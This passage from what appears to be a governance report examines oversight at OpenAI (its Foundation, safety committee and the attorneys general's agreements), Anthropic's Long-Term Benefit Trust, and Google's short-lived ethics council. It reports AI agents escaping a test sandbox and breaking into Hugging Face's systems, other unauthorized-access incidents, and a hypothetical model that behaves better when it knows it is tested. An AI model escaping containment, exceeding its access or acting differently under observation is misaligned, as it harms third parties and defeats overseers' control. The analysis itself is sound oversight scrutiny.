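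A greater weakness is that the Foundation has its rights only while it holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. The Foundation must notify Bonta in writing at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. The same applies to moving either headquarters out of California. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

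Bonta would receive notice of a proposal but could not veto it. He would have three weeks to study it, with help from experts whom the Foundation must pay for. If he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to block it. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's consent.

The most unusual term requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. If tests of a new model revealed a possible danger, and investigating it would cost a billion dollars in lost sales, the directors could not count the shareholders'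 loss as a reason to release the model without investigating. On most other questions, they must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as at any PBC.

This rule is much stricter than the ordinary duty, but a determined director could get around it by arguing that OpenAI can only fulfil its mission if it stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead takes revenue. The billion dollars would then count as a means to the mission, and a court would struggle to tell that reasoning from ordinary commercial pressure. Not For Private Gain points out that the rule also does not explicitly cover decisions that affect safety less directly, such as lobbying.

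The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is useful because the company writes those thresholds and may not have foreseen a danger. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

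OpenAI must give Bonta a copy of that contract and tell him in advance of any material change to the committee's authority. But the company has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval. A major model launch presumably does, but it is less clear whether a training run, an internal test or a deal with the Pentagon does.

Two terms are meant to give the committee some independence from the company. First, its chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though the chair can observe the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Second, another Foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year. All other directors may sit on both boards if the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train them each year on their separate duties.

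The attorneys general also negotiated for their own states. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California and mentions the thousands of jobs it provides there. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's promise to stay in California alongside the protection of charitable assets and the priority given to safety. An elected official would naturally want this, but it gives Bonta, who enforces OpenAI's duty to humanity, a reason not to drive the company away.

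### Two requests for delay

Kolter testified about the committee's work in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

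His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers submit. He gave it under oath, though he had an interest in showing that his committee works. The committee seems better informed than the 2023 board, whose members still disagree with Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo went through a safety review.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter's description would fit both a two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month halt over a dangerous capability. The public also does not know whether the requests came before or after the October 2025 agreements.

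The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee's judgment, or that the committee has never asked for a costly delay. In 2023, the board failed to enforce a decision that threatened the jobs and shares of almost everyone at the company. Neither of the two delays seems to have caused a similar fight, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the committee blocked a model that a year's revenue depended on.

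### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The immediate damage was limited, but the incident seriously tested the new arrangements, partly because there had been warnings for two months.

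Not For Private Gain compiled the warnings largely from OpenAI's disclosures. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7.

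Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI said on July 21 that the models were its own.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Both could be true if the security team had noticed something odd on OpenAI's network without realizing that another company was under attack.

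All of the SSC's known actions came afterwards. OpenAI said on July 21 that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, that the review involved outside advisers, and that staff were regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their effects. A week later, it said it would go over the results with the committee once the review was complete. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the messages in May, the advice of June 27 or the decision to resume testing on July 7.

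There are reasons to suspect that nobody had told the committee about the incident. The committee's best-documented work is reviewing models before release, and this incident happened during internal testing. OpenAI said the more capable of the models involved was a research prototype that it never intended to release, so a release review might never have covered it. The chair is entitled to the safety information that the company's directors receive, but wouldn't learn of an incident this way if managers didn't tell the directors. The people who advised against stopping the test apparently did not think the incident was an emergency, so they had little reason to alert a board.

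This does not entirely excuse the committee, because its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them. It could have asked for regular reports on security failures during tests, and perhaps it did.

Descriptions of the incident can also obscure who was responsible. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling agents "rogue" because the term draws attention away from management's decisions. They have a point, since people decided to keep the tests running, even if the agents' behavior surprised OpenAI. An oversight committee can examine such decisions and, if it hears of them in time, reverse them.

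### Staff, directors and an outdated framework

In early September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain published its assessment of the first ten months. It reviewed the agreements in full and found OpenAI compliant, or presumably compliant, with most clauses. For example, the Foundation still held its Class N shares, and Kolter still chaired the committee. The coalition's main complaints were about whether the Foundation could use its powers.

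It found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were to work on grants and general operations. The Foundation had no chief executive. The SSC therefore consisted of part-time directors who had to supervise the safety work of a company with thousands of employees.

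When asked at the trial whether the non-profit had staff working on AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that it did not. He called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It makes sense to keep the researchers in the company, close to the models, but directors who want to check the researchers' conclusions need their own staff who can interpret the test results. That would take only a handful of people.

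The agreements require the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation's directors have either not asked for more or not insisted on it.

When the Not For Private Gain coalition complained about the boards, all ten of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. By the coalition's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and the bank BNY, which are also customers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides whether directors' outside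 interests affect their independence.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. The argument has some merit, because separate boards could disagree or withhold information from each other, whereas a shared director who learns of a danger at a company meeting also knows about it at the Foundation's. However, the Foundation's strongest power is to replace the company's directors, and almost everyone who holds that power is one of those directors. They might remove a colleague, but they are unlikely to conclude that the whole board has failed.

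The third complaint concerns the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. OpenAI promises in the framework to review it at least once a year, but last updated it in April 2025. That version predates the restructuring, so it does not mention the committee's power under the agreements to halt a release. It also sets no safeguards for models at the "critical" level of danger, which OpenAI was supposed to add before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not yet updated the framework when it announced in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, that its Astra model had reached the critical level in cybersecurity.

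OpenAI had acknowledged part of this problem two weeks earlier, on August 18, when it said it was rewriting the framework and had changed several safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also paused many of Astra's training and testing workloads until they met stricter security requirements. The pause is a sacrifice for a company competing with others, and Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit for it. But the coalition objects to the order of events, because the framework is meant to keep a company from having to invent its safeguards under pressure.

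OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. It mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company, like those in the Hugging Face incident. Under SB 53, violating the Frontier Governance Framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but violating the Preparedness Framework does not expose OpenAI to the same penalty.

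In November 2026, OpenAI let in outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will independently evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. If their findings reach the Safety and Security Committee directly, the committee will have a source of information other than management. The assessors would still be a poor substitute for staff of its own, because the committee would not choose what they study.

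### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On September 9, about a week after Not For Private Gain's assessment, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The Foundation says he will keep that role but recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

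Christiano observes meetings of the company's board but cannot vote. Before his appointment, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company, so every other member of the committee must have sat on both boards. The committee now has two members whose sole duty is to the Foundation and its mission. Christiano also has the technical background to question a safety evaluation in detail, and he said on joining that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem".

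The appointment came seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Delaware asked for two such directors, including the committee's chair, and the appointment meets that condition. California's wording is slightly different: "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the non-profit) must serve only on that board. This could mean that someone already there in October 2025 had to leave the company's board. OpenAI's description, in which a second director would "transition" to the Foundation, suggests the same. But there would be little point in disputing the wording, because a new director with no history on the company's board is probably more independent than one who has just left it.

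*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. It also suggests that OpenAI was seeking good publicity during an uproar over its safety practices. Even if so, the committee gained a well-qualified member. The criticism of the numbers is stronger. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now off the company's board, and the other nine can outvote them whenever a question goes to the full Foundation board.

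### The missing report and the planned listing

The agreements also require the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware ordinarily requires of PBCs. No report had appeared by early September 2026, and none seems to have come out by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no calendar date, so OpenAI could argue that it can finish the year before reporting on it, though that argument gets weaker with each month.

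The memorandum also gives little detail about what the report must contain. A report that described the Foundation's grants and the number of people using ChatGPT might satisfy it. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose when the committee has delayed releases, what staff the committee has, how it learns of security incidents and how it has responded to them. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

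Some answers may come from a stock listing instead. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. The company's finance chief told employees in August that it would be public in 2027 or sooner. Companies that sell stock to the public have to describe their share classes and who controls them, as Anthropic did. OpenAI's filing would therefore probably explain the Class N shares in detail, and perhaps the committee's contract.

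A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The company would still need the Foundation's approval to reduce the Foundation's rights, and Bonta would still get his 21 days' notice. But issuing new shares would shrink the Foundation's stake, making it easier for other investors to reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may already have cut the stake to about 22%. A listing would probably also increase the pressure to make money for shareholders, according to the Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*.

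A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue the directors, as Anthropic's listing did. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the minimum holding needed to sue would fall from about $17 billion in shares to $2 million. If an investor sued because the committee's delays were too expensive, the directors could cite the rule that they may consider only the mission as a defense.

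### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose himself. According to Bloomberg, he asked the court to award tens of billions of dollars in damages, undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their positions. A complete win in May 2026 would have undone the structure that two attorneys general had accepted seven months earlier.

Musk lost because he sued after the legal deadline. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. KTVU reported that Musk said he would appeal.

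The time limit is a particular problem for anyone who wants to hold a charity to its purpose. OpenAI changed gradually, adding a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, taking billions of dollars from Microsoft and then removing the cap on investors' profits. Someone who sues at the first step has little evidence that the purpose is in danger and may look paranoid, but by the time the evidence is strong, the time limit may have passed.

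Musk was also an unusual plaintiff. He was a co-founder who could afford years of litigation, and OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a competitor. Most people the charity is meant to benefit have no such history with it and could not have brought the case. The verdict therefore leaves enforcement mostly to the attorneys general. The jury's finding of delay applied only to Musk, and the attorneys general have agreements containing specific promises, whose breach is easier to prove than the breach of a general duty to benefit humanity.

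Although the lawsuit failed, the public learned more about the committee from it than from the agreements. Kolter's account of the two delays and Taylor's description of the Foundation both come from the trial. Bonta's office meets senior company staff every quarter and members of the Foundation's board twice a year, but nothing about those meetings is public.

### California sues

The Hugging Face incident brought inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states. On August 3, a group of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general demanded information, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Bonta served a subpoena on September 30 and sued both the Foundation and the company on November 16.

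His complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the office of California Attorney General Bonta. The complaint disputes that OpenAI cooperated. It alleges that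 the company answered Bonta's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than claiming that OpenAI had broken the 2025 agreement. This was probably easier. To show that directors had considered something other than the mission, he would need evidence of what they knew and why they acted, and they may have known nothing about the tests. Under the laws he chose, he can rely on what OpenAI told the public and what its models did.

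The fines would be small for OpenAI unless a court counted a very large number of violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 80 violations would cost each one $200,000. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how it tests its models. Such an order could cover the internal experiments that the SSC's release reviews may have missed, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it disobeyed.

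## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to oversee its mission. The trust has up to five members from outside the company, who have no financial stake in it and have the right to elect most of its directors. Because Anthropic has never been a charity, no attorney general supervises its mission the way California's and Delaware's supervise OpenAI's. The trustees kept their right to elect most directors when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, but for months that year their appointees did not make up a majority of the board. The listing also gave the founders a block of votes that may let them overrule the trust if employees agree.

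### A share that elects directors

In 2021 Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. This work led to the trust, which Anthropic presented in 2023 as an experiment it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

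The trust's power comes from a special kind of stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or as the company raised enough money. Anthropic promised that they would be able to elect a majority within four years in any event, by 2027. The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

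Anthropic said the increase was gradual because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure, and because it thought a young company works best when few people have to agree.

Class T also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the charter in force before the listing, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Notice does not let the trustees veto an action, but if they learned that Anthropic was about to hand a powerful model to another company, they could urge the directors to stop the deal and could replace any who refused. They would not have to rely on an employee to tip them off, at least for actions that require notice.

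The trustees choose directors and offer advice, but they canngive the directors orders. Anthropic states in its filing to go public that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust could do so only through the directors it elects.

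### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, and each serves a one-year term. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and consider their views.

Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, a point the company repeated when Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee (Anthropic, 2026). They therefore lose no money by supporting a costly delay. This removes one of the pressures on OpenAI in 2023, when many of the employees demanding Altman's return were about to sell shares.

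The trustees' independence from the company's management is harder to guarantee. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they can drop a colleague for doing no work or for annoying the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

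The trust has changed almost completely since 2023:

| Date | Trustees | Directors elected by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny and Zach Robinson are the first five; Matheny leaves in December | None |
| April and May 2024 | Christiano leaves | Jay Kreps joins |
| May and June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | Reed Hastings joins |
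| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | |
| February 2026 | | Chris Liddell joins |
| April 2026 | | Vas Narasimhan joins, making four of seven |
| May 2026 | | Kreps leaves, making three of six |
| July 2026 | Anthropic announces Bernanke's appointment | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins; one seat is empty | Kreps's seat is still empty on October 7 |

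By late October, Shah was the only original trustee left. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) named four trustees, and Cuéllar was no longer among them. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Fontaine heads a national security think tank. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the appointment of Stubbs, a physicist who advises the government on security.

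The trustees are accomplished people, but none made a career in AI alignment. Christiano did, and he now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing sensible directors, but it is less reassuring if the trustees ever have to judge whether those directors were right to accept a disputed safety test.

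### Was the trust slow to use its seats?

The trust was due to gain the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board by 2027, or earlier if the company met fundraising milestones set in 2023. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, so it very probably met them long before the deadline. The trust certainly had the right by April 14, 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Kreps, a software entrepreneur, Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic did not say that the trust had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment, but loops concluded by elimination that the trust must have.

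Those four gave the trust's appointees their first board majority, which lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on May 22. The resignation left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The seat was still vacant on October 7.

The empty seat left the board with six directors, so a vote could end in a tie. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, he would have decided. The trustees could have removed this possibility by appointing one more director. During the vacancy, they added two new trustees, Bernanke and Stubbs.

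The trust's first appointment also seems to have come late. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, Vox reported that the trust would elect a director in the fall of 2023. Kreps joined in May 2024.

In the trustees' defense, they met the 2027 deadline with time to spare. A director of such a company also needs to be experienced, willing and free of conflicts, which rules out many people in the technology industry. loops presumed that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. A hasty choice could also do lasting damage, since the trust exerts almost all its influence through the people it picks. These are decent reasons for taking a few months over the first appointment. They are weaker for the vacancy in 2026, when every month without a fourth director left the chief executive with the deciding vote while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to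 the public.

### The argument that the trust is powerless

AI Lab Watch raised a more basic objection while the trust was still new. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large the supermajority had to be. It also had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check it for other weaknesses.

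The missing number matters because the trustees could defy most investors and keep their powers if 85% of the votes were needed to override them. If 60% were enough and a few large investors held that much, the trustees would keep their powers only as long as those investors allowed it. AI Lab Watch suspected that Amazon and Google, which had invested heavily in Anthropic, might hold a large fraction of the shares. It added that stockholders might never have to use the override, because trustees who knew about it could avoid provoking them.

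AI Lab Watch also inferred from Anthropic's silence that the percentage would probably look bad, since publishing it would hardly burden the company. This is the weakest part of the argument. Companies keep investor agreements private for many ordinary reasons, including investors' wishes. Still, Anthropic was asking the public to be reassured by the trust, so it is fair to ask for the terms first.

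Anthropic explained its reasons for the override when it introduced the trust. It wanted an arrangement that could withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but thought anyone was unlikely to design one correctly on the first try, so it included the override as a "failsafe". The majority required would rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected to have more experience and less need to make changes by then.

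Some kind of override is easy to defend, because without one, five people who choose their own successors would control most of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and hardly anyone could correct them if they became careless or were captured by a faction. AI Lab Watch agreed that other groups might need power over the trust, but objected to the secrecy. In its reply, Anthropic explained why an override exists but did not address whether it is hard enough to use.

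In the charter in force before the listing, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops therefore presumed that any override was in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October 2026. A separate voting agreement was also private. The trust appeared to have joined it, and it could conceivably bind the trust to appoint certain directors.

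### What the filing changed

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and the share structure in its prospectus makes one version of the "powerless trust" argument much less plausible. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, have no votes except where the law requires them. Ordinary investors have little more voting power. They paid about $81 billion for 980 million Class A shares, priced at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), but all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote, however many Anthropic issues.

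The other 50.1% belongs to the single Class F share, which is held by a company of the seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the plan. Issuing new stock cannot dilute the founders' share, and the founders can give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do, without losing their majority.

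Founders often keep control when a technology company goes public. Anthropic's founders, unusually, share it with a body they cannot outvote in elections for most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes Anthropic's stated reason for the founders' share of control, which is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

Two rules limit the founders' control. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the number of founders in the founders' company has been below three for 90 days, so the seven founders keep control even if any four of them leave. After their control ends, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some directors in any one year.

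Class T has no expiry date. Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust's powers when it was created:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, trustees could have picked directors who would vote to expand the trust's powers.
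- A supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees.

The founders' share of the vote changes the last route most. Outside investors cannot assemble even a bare majority of the general vote against the founders, who start with 50.1%. By Lichtenberg's account, each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. On his figures, these shares together make up roughly a tenth of the company, which would bring the founders to at least 55% of the general vote if they all voted together. That would take them much of the way to most supermajorities, though their total will fall as they give shares away.

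Employees may supply the remaining votes. The filing creates another class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the founders. It carries votes on only a few matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving staff tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker also found that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

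If Mowshowitz is right, AI Lab Watch was right that others could overrule the trust but wrong about who could. The executives whom the trust is supposed to hold to account could do it with the help of their staff, but Amazon and Google could not. This arrangement protects Anthropic's mission from investors who care only about profit. It offers much less protection if the founders are mistaken.

The employees' vote is a real check, because many of Anthropic's staff joined out of concern about AI risk and could refuse to weaken the trust. But it works only if employees disagree with the founders, and OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with Altman in 2023.

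The trust exists to provide independent oversight, but its control of the board also exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

### If the trust's directors wanted to delay a model

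Suppose Anthropic's testers find signs in 2027 that a new model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. The four directors elected by the trust want three more months of testing. The founders think the existing safeguards are good enough, and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

The decision whether to release a dangerous model may not reach the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on such a decision. If executives treated the release as an ordinary business decision, the directors might hear of the test results only after customers were using the model. The trustees would be in no better position, because they have to know what to ask for.

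If the directors did learn in time, they could take up the matter themselves. If all seven seats were filled and the trust's four directors voted together, they would outvote the other three. They could order the delay and, if Dario Amodei defied them, dismiss him as chief executive.

The delay would fail if even one of the four directors thought the tests were sufficient. If one of their seats were empty, as it was for much of 2026, the vote could be three to three, and the chief executive would break the tie if the old rule survived the listing. The trustees could then appoint a fourth director who shared the other three's caution, but the launch might happen before they found one.

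The founders could not remove the trust's four directors. Their 50.1% would let them replace the other three directors and pass a shareholder resolution in favor of release, but shareholders do not run the company, so the trust's directors could ignore the resolution. The founders also could not remove the trustees, who answer to one another. They could try to persuade the trustees, and would have a good opportunity to do so because the trustees must consult the company when choosing new trustees.

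The founders' strongest formal move would be to ask employees to join them in curbing the trust. Even if they had the votes, this would take time and attract attention at a listed company, and the model would stay unreleased in the meantime. The trust's directors would therefore have the better legal position in a dispute lasting a few weeks, but the founders probably would in a longer one if employees supported them.

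The founders could also threaten to leave and take employees with them, as Altman's supporters did. They would have more to lose than Altman, who had no special voting share. If five of the seven gave up their places in the founders' company, the founders' voting control would end after 90 days, and the trust would have the most power at Anthropic. But that would help the directors little if the company had lost its researchers.

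A shareholder lawsuit over the delay would probably fail if the directors had studied the evidence.

Four votes would also be enough to release a model over the founders' objections, if the founders wanted a delay and the trust's directors, who include executives from other industries, thought it excessive. The trust can shift power away from the founders, but whether that makes Anthropic more careful depends on whom it has appointed.

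### Whether the trust has ever changed a decision

There is no public example of the trust stopping, delaying or changing an Anthropic decision about a model, including under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for testing dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. The trustees have no authority over management or strategy, so they could advise on such a decision but not make it. There is also no public record of advice from them that Anthropic followed or rejected.

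The clearest evidence of the trust's influence is who sits on the board. When Bahl and Robinson stepped down, Anthropic (2026) quoted Shah thanking them for their part in appointing Kreps and Hastings. Two of the trust's later choices, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. The directors most directly responsible for safety were therefore chosen by the trust, not the founders. That is meaningful, but there is no public record of the committee requiring a change.

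The public record on this point is better for OpenAI's arrangement, because Musk's lawsuit revealed that its safety committee twice requested a delay. No Anthropic trustee or director has testified under oath in a comparable case, so the trust may have been just as active without outsiders knowing.

The trust's silence would also fit its design. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected them to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reasons to test models carefully instead of racing to be first. If no such event had arisen, outsiders would have difficulty telling a trust that worked perfectly from one that did nothing.

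In at least one case, the trustees might have been expected to act. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It later described changes to its alignment and security work and said it was planning an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It is not publicly known when the trustees heard about the incidents, whether they asked for any of those changes, or whether the response satisfied them. The trust's fourth board seat was empty at the time.

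After the listing, investors would quickly find out if the trustees removed a director or left another seat vacant, because a company with publicly traded shares generally has to disclose a director's departure within four business days. But the company does not have to disclose what the trustees advised beforehand.

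## Oversight bodies given up at Google, DeepMind and xAI

In 2019, Google ended an outside ethics council nine days after announcing it. It needed no one's votes to do so, whereas Anthropic's founders would need their employees' votes to curb the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A few months before the council ended, a reorganization had ended the panel that reviewed the health work of DeepMind, Google's London AI company. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, and hardly anyone noticed for more than a year.

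### Google's external council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced the members, who included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Walker, Google's head of global affairs, did not offer the members any power to stop a product or demand documents.

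Google's choice of council members drew objections. Within a week, one person had declined the invitation and Google staff were petitioning against another, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Business Standard's *Google's AI board dissolved within a week of birth* reported that more than 2,300 employees signed the petition, which called for James's removal over her past comments about LGBTQ people and immigrants. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, also revived old divisions inside Google.

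Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that Google told Vox on April 4 it was cancelling the council. Google added a note to Walker's announcement saying that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted", and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Google was at least open about ending the council, and it can't have done so to escape unwelcome advice, because the council had barely begun. The pressure came from Google's own staff, who were holding the company to account in their way. But the decision was Google's alone, and it could have kept the council and replaced the disputed members.

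### The reviewers at DeepMind Health

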